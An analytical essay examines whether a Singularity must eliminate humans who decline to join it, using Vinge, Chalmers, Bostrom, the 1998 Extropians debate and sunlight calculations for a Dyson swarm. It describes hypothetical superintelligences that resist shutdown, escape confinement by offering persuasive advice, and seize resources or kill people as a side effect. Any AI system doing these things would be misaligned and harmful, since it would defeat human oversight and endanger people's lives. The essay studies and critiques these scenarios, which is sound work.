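# Would a technological Singularity have to eliminate the humans who stay out of it?

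## The claim, the objection and what "must" requires

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence exists and drives change faster than ordinary humans can follow or steer. People who look forward to it expect cures, wealth and very long lives. One objection, informally labelled the "meat grinder", is that superintelligent machines, or people who had turned themselves into something far beyond human, would consume or destroy everyone who did not join them. The idea dates back to at least the 1990s. *Singularity Analysis*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), lists among its possible futures one in which posthuman entities have no use for humans and "grind us up for spare atoms".

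### The Singularity and the people outside it

The modern idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, who presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His main comparison was with evolution, since animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can try out plans in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds with a similar advantage over humans would make human forecasts useless, so he borrowed the term "singularity", which refers to the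 point where a model breaks down.

A superintelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested as a standard that it be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Takeoff is the period in which machine or upgraded intelligence goes from about human level to superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good gave the reason to expect a short takeoff in 1965, when he pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that beats humans at all such tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one.

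Chalmers quotes a calculation of how fast this might go. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the people who design computers. Once the designers are programs, each doubling also speeds up the designers, so the next one takes half as long: two years, then one year, then six months, then three months. These intervals add up to four years, though physical limits would stop the doubling long before speed became infinite. Chalmers allows decades for each large step. The pace matters to people who stay out, because a slow takeoff leaves them time to bargain, legislate or move away.

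In a later definition, quoted on the website Centauri Dreams, Vinge wrote that people may "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. The words in brackets allow for some people becoming such creatures while others stay human. One possible route is uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer, either by replacing the brain's parts one after another or by scanning the brain and running the result. People might also merge with machines or change their biology radically. Posthumans are minds that began as human, or descend from such minds, and have changed far beyond human abilities. Non-participants are the humans who take none of these routes, whether they refuse or cannot get access.

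### Four premises

The objection relies on the idea of an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained it with a robot whose only aim is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It could also use more computing power and, as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds, money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Space, time, free energy and matter help with nearly everything, and a system whose only goal is to play chess has no built-in reason to care whether it hurts anyone in getting them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with pioneering the topic and stated two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go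 with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents, across a wide range of final goals and situations, are likely to seek the same few means.

From there the meat-grinder argument takes four premises:

1. A superintelligence seeks resources without a limit.
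2. What non-participants need in order to live is among those resources.
3. The superintelligence has the power to take it.
4. Nothing (its own values, trade, law or cost) makes it refrain.

If all four hold, non-participants die. No hatred comes into it. These would be side-effect killings, meaning deaths caused by what a superintelligence does for other ends, without any aim to kill. (A superintelligence might also kill people because they threaten it. That is a separate route, and it could work even for a machine with a modest appetite.)

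Omohundro's chess robot doesn't fully support the premise about appetite, which requires that a system never stop seeking resources. The example supports a weaker claim, that extra matter and energy plausibly help with almost any goal. A robot built to play as many games as possible can always use another processor, but one built to win a single game has much less use for a second planet, although it might use a lot of resources to prevent interference. The premise therefore depends on what kind of goal the system has, and Bostrom's "wide range" allows for exceptions.

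Non-participants need air, water, farmland, sunlight, and a planet neither too hot nor too cold. Chalmers raised the worry that humans and AI systems in the same physical environment may compete for space and energy. A machine could almost certainly find some use for the things humans need. Whether it would refrain from taking them depends partly on how much it would gain, given that most of the solar system's matter and light is elsewhere.

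Vinge used a thought experiment to argue that a superintelligence would have the power to escape confinement. You are the prisoner, and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. At that ratio, a year of your thought takes about half a minute of your jailers' time. Vinge called a fast mind of the human kind weak superhumanity, and he thought a mind of a better kind would be a much more serious matter. Chalmers agreed that if a superintelligence wants to leave a virtual world, it almost certainly will. These arguments give good reason to doubt confinement, but weaker reason to think that an escaped superintelligence could take a planet from several billion people. The objector also needs some account of factories, weapons or persuasion to show that.

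Most of the argument is about the premise that nothing makes it refrain, which has to exclude many possible restraints, including law and values. The economist Robin Hanson has held that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers answered that a system much more powerful than humans would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. If Kant was right that a fully rational being is also fully moral, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion", and its products would presumably be benign. Chalmers found Hume's opposite view, that values are independent of reasoning, more persuasive but would not call the matter settled.

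### Three strengths of "must"

Someone who says that a Singularity must eliminate non-participants could mean any of three claims:

- Elimination in every Singularity: there is no way for one to happen in which non-participants survive.
- Elimination by default: non-participants die unless somebody takes deliberate and successful steps to prevent it.
- Elimination as a serious possibility: the chance is large enough that people deciding whether to go ahead should give it weight.

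The claim is about every Singularity, so one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it, even an unlikely one. The counterexample must contain a real Singularity, in which superintelligence exists and is in the lead, and the people who stay out of it must survive.

Vinge's own essay describes a Singularity that spares the humans who stay out of it. Near the end, he imagines a Singularity tailored to our most extravagant hopes. Humans would become their own successors, and those who remained unaltered would receive "benign treatment", perhaps even with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Superhuman minds run that world, and the "stay-behinds", as he calls them, live in it. The story contradicts the premise that nothing makes a superintelligence refrain, since here its values do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite as a reason for fear, also supports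 this possibility. If more or less any final goal can go with great intelligence, then so can the goal of leaving non-participants in peace. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the possibility of such a goal doesn't make it easy to give to a machine in practice.

One could object that the story is coherent but impossible in practice, because competition would eliminate the kind superintelligences. The objection has some merit. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, so human rivalry would favor the dangerous models. Chalmers remarked that systems which have evolved by maximizing their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to other species. But for the objection to save the universal claim, competition would have to eliminate kind superintelligences in every case, including where a single superintelligence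 is so far ahead that it has no competitors. Neither Vinge nor Chalmers argues for that. Their remarks support the view that a benign outcome is hard to reach and hard to keep, which is roughly the claim about defaults.

Vinge's happy case doesn't refute the claim that elimination is the default, because it describes a Singularity that somebody has tailored. Bostrom made a claim of this second strength in a 2014 book, where he wrote that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to test whether instrumental convergence supports that sentence. He imagined an agent whose desires are drawn at random, and concluded that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition. One reply, which seems fair, is that his models leave out the relevant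 actions, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue whatever it wants later. Nobody will build a superintelligence by drawing its desires at random, so the result also gives little evidence either way about machines that people train or design for a purpose. Someone who wants to refute the default claim has to show that non-participants would survive without special precautions, for instance because sparing them would take almost no resources and the superintelligence would ordinarily have some reason to give those up.

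The claim that elimination is a serious possibility is even harder to refute. Vinge himself held it. In the same essay where he imagines benign treatment, he says the posthuman era could be "pretty bad" and calls the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility". To refute the claim, a defender would have to show that the probability of elimination is negligible, which stories of good outcomes can't do. Likewise, a story of extermination shows that elimination is possible, but not that it happens in every case or even by default. An objector who retreats from "must" to "might well" gives up the charge that a Singularity is murderous by nature, but keeps most of the objection's practical force, since few people would accept a considerable risk of killing everyone who declined to take part.

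All three claims are conditional on a Singularity taking place. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) thinks that Chalmers's reasoning for expecting one is faulty. If it were sound, he argues, the Singularity would already exist, in which case he suggests we are doomed. If Prinz is right about the reasoning, there may be less to worry about, but his objection doesn't settle what a Singularity would do to the people outside it.

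### Two kinds of indifference

People who find the meat-grinder argument far-fetched often say that a superintelligence would be indifferent to us. This can mean that it would not want, or would hardly miss, the resources that non-participants need (resource indifference), or that it would give no weight to whether humans live or die (indifference to humans). The two sound equally reassuring in conversation and are easy to confuse.

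Suppose a superintelligence wants only to prove theorems. It bears nobody ill will, but it places no value on human life. More hardware would let it prove more theorems, so it covers the world's farmland with solar panels and processors, and the people who lived on the crops starve. They die because the machine has a use for their farmland and is indifferent to them. Chalmers makes the same point about a system that values scientific progress and is neutral on human existence, arguing that we cannot expect humans to survive it in the long run. If the theorem prover instead ran on a power source that made sunlight and soil worthless to it, the farmers could go on farming even though it cared no more about humans than before.

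Yudkowsky separated the two in 1998, when members of the Extropians mailing list were arguing over the same matter. He asked whether superintelligences would still need atoms, whether they would value humans, and, if so, whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they need atoms and do not value humans, he wrote, we are dead. If they neither need atoms nor value humans, they probably either give us all the capacity we want, on the theory that this encourages Singularities, or leave us alone with our atoms. If they value humans and also need atoms, they keep people as humans forever or turn them into posthumans, whichever is more efficient. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question and said he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

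A defender who argues that superintelligences would be too far above us to take any interest in us has shown only that they would be indifferent to humans, and indifference by itself is dangerous. The defender still needs an argument about resources, or a reason why even very little concern for humans would be enough.

### What counts as surviving

It is unclear whether forced upgrading, which Yudkowsky asks about, counts as "elimination". If a superintelligence turns every holdout into a posthuman, no non-participants are left, but it may be that nobody has died.

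Chalmers writes that once there are machines of greater than human intelligence, there seem to be four options for us: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the superior minds, because at least one of the two groups lives in a virtual world of its own. Under inferiority, the two groups share a world and interact, with humans as the lesser party. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the result. Chalmers expects that keeping pace with the machines in the long run would probably mean giving up the biological brain altogether.

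Isolation and inferiority both count as surviving as a non-participant, except that a person who uploads into a secluded virtual world is no longer a non-participant. Chalmers likes neither option. He sees isolation as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that shuts out progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable when the other party runs enormously faster, and that it could deprive human lives of significance even if the machines value human happiness above all else. But the meat-grinder argument predicts that non-participants will die, so even a diminished life under machines that could have taken everything is a counterexample to it.

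People who integrate do not count as staying out, however well it turns out for them. Neither do the human-equivalent programs that Vinge imagined as components of larger minds, though he thought they might be the closest things in that world to what we now call human. Talk of being overtaken can leave unclear whether those who stay out survive. *The Extropian Creed* reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", which could mean that they live quietly in isolation or that they die.

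Chalmers asks what "our" place would be, as though humanity would take one of the four options together. The objection arises because people might split between them. Some could integrate while others live on, either beside them as inferiors or in isolation. In the meat-grinder outcome, some integrate and the rest go extinct, and the minds that use up the resources the others lived on may include their former neighbors.

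## The 1998 dispute on the Extropians mailing list

Much of the early argument about who would survive a Singularity took place on the public mailing list of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. Yudkowsky (1998) told a newcomer that the philosophy centered on technological advance, especially enhancement of the self. According to *The Extropian Creed*, most Extropians were also radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. This may be why hardly anyone in these exchanges expected the law to protect people who stayed out of a Singularity.

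Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson all wrote on the list, as did the programmer Hal Finney and the science fiction writer Damien Broderick. Vinge joined them in September 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says that 13 of the 34 people he invited to comment on Vinge's idea did so, and that two weeks of open discussion on the list followed. By then other members had been arguing for months about whether ordinary humans would survive the Singularity.

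### "Singularity or Holocaust?"

On February 21, 1998, a list member called den Otter wrote that transhumanists (people who want technology to take them beyond human limits) had almost no chance of making it past the Singularity unless they got organized. "The powers that be will crush us like worms", he predicted, and only some of the rich and powerful would make it. Four days later, in *Singularity or Holocaust?*, Paul Hughes (1998) wrote that he couldn't argue with this and asked whether anybody saw it differently. He was disturbed that future life on Earth would descend mainly from people far worse than Stalin and Hitler. He added that if natural selection commonly worked this way, life elsewhere in the universe might be no better.

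Den Otter assumed that the winners would be people whose better tools gave them the power to destroy everyone else, and that nothing would make them hold back. He said nothing about atoms, farmland or sunlight, so his version doesn't need the premises about resources.

His remedy was to become one of the winners. In September, den Otter (1998) proposed a "Singularity Club" whose members would raise money, monitor one another closely, and upload and augment themselves at the same time. Anyone could join, though he expected most people to be overtaken before they understood what was happening. By then he called the fate of the rest "very uncertain", a much weaker claim than that they would be crushed, but his plan did nothing for anyone who preferred to stay human.

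### Sudden or slow

Eugene Leitl (1998) replied to Hughes the next day that "incomprehensible" would be a better word than "criminal". He was describing killing as a side effect, and asked whether Hughes felt like a monster for having made a world of self-copying clays or rock bacteria impossible.

Another member, Doug Bailey, then argued that nobody, however powerful, could prepare effectively for a Singularity. Leitl replied on February 27 that this depended on the kind of Singularity. He called the worst kind a "Blight", a name from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In a Blight, one or several malignant or indifferent superintelligences would emerge suddenly, perhaps from the Web or from an experiment with evolving software, and humans would have no chance. In a benign or slow Singularity, a person could keep up by changing step by step.

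A slow Singularity is better for people who are willing to change. Leitl thought that anyone who did not follow would be in danger even in the short run, and that many people would choose not to. He saw no way for flesh to last even halfway through what he called a Darwinian Singularity, and he doubted that uploads who wanted to stay much as they were would last either. His two kinds of Singularity therefore end in much the same way for non-participants, except that in the slow one they can make a choice first. He did not consider what else they might do with the extra time, such as bargaining or moving away.

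Leitl was pessimistic because of competition. On February 28 he argued that Darwinian systems tend to maximize the habitat they can obtain, which should lead to the restructuring of matter on a global scale. This supports the premise about appetite differently from Omohundro's chess robot, because no machine has to reason that more matter would serve its goals. If some self-copying machines expand and others stop, the ones that expand will soon make up nearly the whole population, and they will spread into whatever humans live on. The argument is strong where many replicators compete and can vary, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a single superintelligence with no rivals, or of a group able to enforce limits on copying. Leitl did not claim certainty, and in the same message he challenged Bailey to prove that a Blight was inevitable.

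Uploads' need for resources looks less urgent under one of Leitl's own figures. He passed on an estimate that three bottles of carbon nanotube circuitry would out-compute all human brains. He found that hard to believe and offered a more cautious figure of one person per waterglass. At a quarter of a liter each, hardware for the six billion people alive at the time would still fit in a cube about 115 meters on a side. A society of uploads that size would hardly need anyone's farmland for its processors. But Leitl went on to consider what a cubic mile of the circuitry could do, and a population that kept growing would eventually fill that too.

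Members of the list never agreed on how fast a Singularity would happen. In the selected September posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to arrive between an hour and a year after the first machine of more than human ability. Hanson was unconvinced, calculating that output might double only every two years or so even if computing power governed progress and kept growing at its existing rate after it dominated the economy.

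### Who gets there first

Randall Randall (1998) thought the danger depended on how many breakthroughs there would be. If there were a series of equally important advances, many people would be close behind the richest and most powerful, and nobody could crush anyone else. But he expected a single decisive advance, which would be dangerous. His candidate was molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, specifically an "assembler" that could copy itself in about an hour. If the number of assemblers doubled every hour, one would become almost 17 million in a day, provided materials and energy held out, so even a one-day lead could be enormous.

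Randall therefore accepted the premise about power but rejected the claim that nothing would restrain the winners. He thought the people who built the assembler would be no more likely to be evil than any other random group of scientists. He also saw no reason for them to hand it to the military, the government or their bosses, since money and most military power would suddenly be pointless. This is a fair answer to den Otter, whose villains were the existing elite, but not to Leitl, because decent scientists can lose control of a self-copying machine, which might not act as decently as they would.

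Anders Sandberg (1998), later a researcher on the long-term future, wrote the most detailed reply. He modeled the world as N players, each with a level of advancement Y:

Y′ₙ = kYₙ + l(ΣYᵢ − NmYₙ)

Here k is the rate at which a player's own advancement feeds further growth, l is how easily advances spread, and m is how much a player loses by sharing. Subtracting one player's equation from another's shows that the gap between them changes at the rate k − lmN. Players in an information society lose very little by sharing, because an author can put a scientific paper on the internet without losing anything. With m near zero, the gap grows at about the rate k however generous the leaders are. Sandberg concluded that helping others would not close the gap unless the leaders also slowed down.

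The same equation has a more hopeful consequence that he did not mention. Whenever advances spread at all, the average player grows faster than the gap, so the gap shrinks as a share of the average. Suppose two players start with 2 units and 1 unit, k is 1, l is 0.1 and sharing is free. After five units of time they have about 679 and 531. The gap has grown from 1 to 148, but the leader now has only about 1.3 times as much as the other player, down from twice as much. The ratio seems the better measure if what matters is whether one side could overpower the other, and in that case the model supports den Otter much less than it appears to. But the model assumes that spreading keeps pace with growth, which may not hold in a very fast takeoff or when the leaders keep secrets.

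Sandberg did not think the leaders would necessarily want to kill the people behind them, even across a huge gap. As long as sharing took little effort, they would benefit from the occasional useful idea. Once the relationship became a burden, they could break off contact and lose nothing, whereas removing people would take resources. So he expected one part of humanity to transcend and leave the rest, by then fairly advanced themselves, "in the dust". This contradicts the premise that nothing would stop the winners from killing the rest, because the resources needed would give them a reason not to. However, the leaders lose nothing by breaking off contact only if the two groups do not want the same things. Sandberg saw this, and said everybody's long-range fate depended on two questions that he left open: whether the have-nots were "economical as feedstock" and whether the Powers had to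 struggle for resources in the solar system.

Sandberg was more worried that the leaders would act out of fear. If the people left behind could hurt them, for instance with a terror weapon, the leaders would have a motive to act even if they wanted nothing the others owned. Goodwill would make an attack less likely but could not rule it out, because a lunatic might still be building a bomb out of old technology. The leaders could try to grow until they were invulnerable, which he considered the only completely stable course, though they might not know when they had succeeded. They could also neutralize the others. Extermination was the traditional method, but it would alarm the group just below the top, who might expect to be next. Surveillance, steering people away from dangerous technologies or "subtle brainwashing" might work instead, so non-participants could survive without remaining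 free.

He thought a world with players at every level would be safer, since the weaker ones could ally against the strongest. He saw secret jumps ahead as the main threat to that balance and recommended mutual openness as protection.

### Would they have any reason to trade?

Philip Witham (1998) answered Sandberg's doubts about equalizing forces by arguing that the market was a very powerful one. Most computing power had ended up in cheap personal computers, because sales pay for design work and the largest market was for cheap machines. People had once expected it to concentrate in a few hands, because whoever had the most could earn the most and buy still more. Witham expected improvements to the human mind to spread as computing power had. A Power who got temporarily ahead would find the possessions and services of "mere Humans" especially cheap, while her own would be too expensive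 for them to buy often. She would therefore buy more from them than she sold to them, which would shift purchasing power back to the humans and let them catch up "to some extent".

On this view, bringing the rest of the world along would serve the winners' own interests, so they would have a reason to refrain. But the argument covers only some non-participants, because Witham's humans catch up partly by buying cheap improvements to themselves. People who could not afford the improvements at first might benefit, but those who refused them on principle could rely only on trade in ordinary goods and services.

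Hughes replied the same evening that nanotechnology would make the usual economic models obsolete, at least until some new resource limit appeared. He argued that self-sufficient "haves" would have no economic reason to keep the "have-nots" around, and some reason to get rid of them, as competitors for shared resources and possible threats. The haves might still keep other people alive for their novelty. If the nobles of sixteenth-century England had become self-sufficient and killed off the rest of Europe, he wrote, few people would have been left to tell new stories or write new plays, and the world would have been very boring. But he added that an AI that kept inventing things to please its owner might supply all the novelty anyone wanted.

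Witham did not accept that scarcity would end. He pointed out that nobody has ever paid the Earth for its raw materials, and that all money goes to labor or to the current owners of things. He argued that people with nanotechnology would still need enormous amounts of software, and that in many fields it takes exponentially more brainpower to make products steadily more complex. This is good reason to think that thinking will stay valuable, but it gives little reason to expect the same of human thinking if machines can do it faster and for less. It also leaves open whether people could then live off wages or property, and whether a superintelligence would gain anything by buying from them instead of taking what they have.

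Michael Lorrey (1998) was calmer. He thought people were already living in the Singularity, and cited his office, where colleagues programmed in COBOL and carried tapes by hand to an old mainframe. They were falling behind technologically, but this was not harming them in any way "outside of their future earnings prospects". He expected people who fell behind by choice to be similarly unharmed, and thought any violence would come from powerful people whom change had made obsolete. Lorrey too denied that the leaders would do the killing, but his example does not address the premises about resources, because his colleagues' employer had no use for the resources that kept them alive. His exception for earnings is also a large one, since people who have to buy food need an income.

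### Insects and self-copying machines

The argument returned in July as a comparison with insects. In a July 21 post, Finney argued that insects understand humans well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid us, and lice, fleas and roaches thrive alongside us without understanding human thought. Humans might likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behavior that mattered to them. Another member, Gerhard Kessell-Haak, doubted that the first generation of transhumans would be as far above humans as humans are above insects.

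Leitl objected on July 23 that there would be no orderly generations to compare. Evolving software might produce a new generation every microsecond or less, and machines might reshape matter in minutes or hours, so humanity would not have "the ghost of a chance to adapt". People would at best perceive a cataclysm, and at worst they would be extinct and perceive nothing. Insects' short generations help them adapt to what humans do, but here humans would have the longer generations. If each software generation took a microsecond, about 800 trillion would pass during one human generation of 25 years.

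The figure makes it very doubtful that humans could keep up by adapting, but it doesn't show that the software would destroy them, because software that evolves inside a computer does not use up any fields. To kill people as a side effect, machines would have to copy themselves out of the matter around them. That happens at Leitl's slower speed of minutes or hours, and the machines would still need energy and suitable materials. Leitl largely assumes appetite, need and power, and argues only that humans would be too slow to respond.

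### Extermination as the right thing to do

Yudkowsky (1998) took a position that nobody else in these exchanges shared. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted on September 7, he wrote that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart for spare atoms. He had believed that the Powers would erase humans only if humans threatened them, but now accepted that "simple efficiency may require it". He was still ready to go ahead, and said that the probability of that outcome could be anywhere from 0% to 90% with little effect on his dedication to the Singularity.

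Den Otter answered that people could control the future if they reached superintelligence first, by upgrading humans instead of building AI. Yudkowsky thought this would take a decade or more, which was far too slow, and said he trusted humans even less than AIs. He also argued that the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. Den Otter granted that AI would probably be quicker, but he thought safety mattered more than speed, and he asked whether Yudkowsky trusted an AI more than himself.

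Yudkowsky also rejected den Otter's division of humanity into survivors and victims. In March 1999, he put the chance that some humans would transcend with their selves intact while others died at "effectively zero" (Yudkowsky 1999), because a person whose self survived would not kill off fellow humans. If he was right, the meat-grinder outcome was very unlikely, and humanity would live or die together. But his reason assumes that the people who transcend are decent and stay that way, whereas den Otter's original warning was about people who were not decent to begin with.

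By December the argument was about whether survival mattered. Yudkowsky had said that his allegiance was to the Singularity first and humanity second. If a friendly Singularity was impossible, he held, human deaths would at least be "the ethically correct thing to do". Hughes replied on December 2 that if he had to choose between logic and survival, he would choose survival every time. He wanted higher intelligence to transform his ego, not delete it.

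Yudkowsky answered that the wish to survive was "a set of genetic puppet strings", an arbitrary product of evolution. He thought there might be real answers about what to value, and he wanted a higher intelligence to find them. He also argued that delay would not help, because advancing technology reduces the resources needed to start a Singularity or to destroy the world. Eventually one person with nanotechnology could do either, and any group large enough to develop the tools would include somebody who cheated. Hughes replied the next day that Yudkowsky's logic was also the product of an evolved brain. Hughes was not prepared to lose his existence to an "arguably greater" intelligence, since speed and complexity do not necessarily make a mind wiser.

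Yudkowsky clarified on December 4 that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself. He was willing to accept that extermination might be ethically correct, and he would defer to a superintelligence on the matter even if he knew that doing so would result in everyone's death. Assuming that there is such a thing as meaning, he gave a 98% probability that the Singularity was a good thing and a 40% probability that human awareness was. Hughes compared Yudkowsky's course to assimilation by the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every species it meets, and said he would rather resist and try to reach higher intelligence on his own terms.

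Yudkowsky and Hughes largely agreed about what a superintelligence would be able to do. Yudkowsky allowed that a moral superintelligence might kill everyone, but only if that was right, so in his view its morality would reliably prevent a wrongful killing. Hughes doubted that greater power would bring better judgment, so he could not count on that protection.

Bostrom raised a different objection, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. Bostrom argued that people already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. Another might be that those now alive should have the chance to survive into the world after the Singularity. He felt fairly sure that waiting a year would be right if it dramatically raised everyone's chances. Yudkowsky replied that if this was the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning, so people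 could leave it to them. If they turned out not to be bound by morality, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out without trying it.

This is a remarkable concession about an experiment that could kill everyone, especially because Yudkowsky did not know whether there was any objective morality for a superintelligence to discover. When Finney asked him, he said that the only honest answer was "I don't know", and that he hoped there was.

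### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By December 2001, Yudkowsky was telling the list that he was sick of hearing the Singularity described as a race that forces out the slow runners (*One humanity, all in the same boat*, 2001). He took longer to give up the reasoning behind his 1998 position, and he explained why in two essays in 2008.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed his old argument from memory. If life has no meaning, then every outcome is worth the same and nobody's choice matters, so one can act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed to find out what it is, so they should build a superintelligence to find out for them. The objection that it would wipe out humanity fails, on this argument, because either wiping out humanity is right, or nothing is right or wrong and so building the superintelligence isn't wrong either. He now thought his mistake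 was the unstated assumption that any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it, which left out the case in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway.

Yudkowsky traced the decisive change to some time after 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls writing a story about a mindless physical device that forced certain outcomes to happen. Comparing it with human intelligence and natural selection led him to the general idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future into a small part of what is possible. It makes little sense to ask whether such a process is wise or good. It steers toward whatever its utility function (a ranking of outcomes) ranks highest, and a designer could in principle give it any function. He then saw that the AI he had designed in 1997 would "pointlessly wipe out the human species" and turn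 everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

A commenter named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind, and that people do not have to build one. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not good optimizers but stood by the insight. The objection matters for the premise about appetite because a mind that does not maximize anything may have no reason to keep acquiring tools.

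The change brought Yudkowsky closer to the meat-grinder argument. In 1998 he thought that morality would stop a superintelligence from killing people wrongly, but he later concluded that intelligence alone does not provide this protection. His later view, like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, still allows for a superintelligence that spares non-participants, but it implies that someone has to build in that restraint. He has since argued that a superintelligence without it would not leave humans even the tiny share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth.

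## Sunlight: what it would cost to leave the Earth lit

Non-participants depend on sunlight for almost everything, and it is also the resource for which it is easiest to calculate what a superintelligence would give up by leaving them their share. Defenders of the Singularity point out that nearly all of the Sun's light misses the Earth, so a superintelligence could collect an enormous amount of energy without taking any of the light that reaches us. Yudkowsky largely agrees with them about the Earth's share, which is about one part in two billion. But that is the share that reaches the Earth when nothing is in the way, and getting the same amount of light through a screen of collectors is harder than it sounds.

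### What a swarm would do to the Earth

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960 as something astronomers might look for around other stars. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, explains that a solid shell, which people often imagine instead, would be gravitationally unstable and under stresses too great for any known material. Separate collectors on their own orbits avoid both problems. The *Dyson Sphere FAQ* gives the area of a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun as about 600 million times the surface area of the Earth. A swarm closer in needs less material, because the area to cover is proportional to the square of its distance from the Sun. At Mercury's distance, the area is about 15 percent as large.

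An economy like today's would not need a complete Dyson swarm. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) puts the world's energy use in 2019 at 18.5 terawatts, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence would have to use roughly 200 billion times as much to take even 1 percent of that output. The threat to the Earth's sunlight therefore depends heavily on a superintelligence seeking unlimited resources. One with a large but finite project might never noticeably dim the Sun.

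Suppose, though, that its demand for energy is unlimited and that it builds inside the Earth's orbit. Some of the collectors will then always be between the Earth and the Sun. How much light they block depends on their total area and on how much they shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives two cases. If no collector ever shades another, collectors with the same total area as a complete sphere around the Sun at their distance capture all the light. If they orbit at random, they capture a share of 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is their total area divided by the area of that sphere. With τ equal to 1, a random swarm captures 63 percent of the light and lets 37 percent through. Capturing 99 percent takes 4.6 times the area of the sphere.

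The Earth would cool dangerously long before the swarm was complete. A planet's temperature varies with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so losing 1 percent of sunlight would cool the Earth by about 0.7°C, and losing 10 percent by about 7.5°C. These are original calculations that leave out feedback from ice or clouds and heat from the swarm itself. If the swarm blocked all sunlight, photosynthesis would stop.

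The dimming might also come with very little warning. The essay *Welfare biology and AI* works through a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors. Collectors already in place power the next round of mining, so construction grows exponentially. The job takes 31 years, but most of the mass moves in the last four. By the essay's estimate, the Earth's sunlight would hardly change for 27 years and would drop by a few percent in the 28th. Nearly all the rest would disappear in the final two or three years.

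### The Earth's share, and the much smaller food share

Yudkowsky's figure for the Earth's share of the light comes from a simple calculation. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. Its share is one area divided by the other:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

With R at 6,371 km and d at 149.6 million km, the Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the Earth. The web essay *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* gives the same share as one part in 2.2 billion, but the percentage printed beside it is a hundred times too large.

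The same essay gives a smaller figure, based on the roughly 100 watts a human body needs. At that rate, 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output and 1/217,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If people needed only this much energy to stay alive, sparing them would take even less of the Sun's output than leaving the Earth lit.

But 800 gigawatts is only the energy in the food people eat. Crops turn very little of the light that falls on them into food, so growing it takes far more energy than it contains. Most of the rest of the Earth's sunlight keeps the oceans liquid and drives the winds and rain. A superintelligence that supplied exactly 800 gigawatts could keep people fed only if it could make food without losing any energy. Even then, they would live on a dark and probably frozen planet with no forests, fisheries or wild animals.

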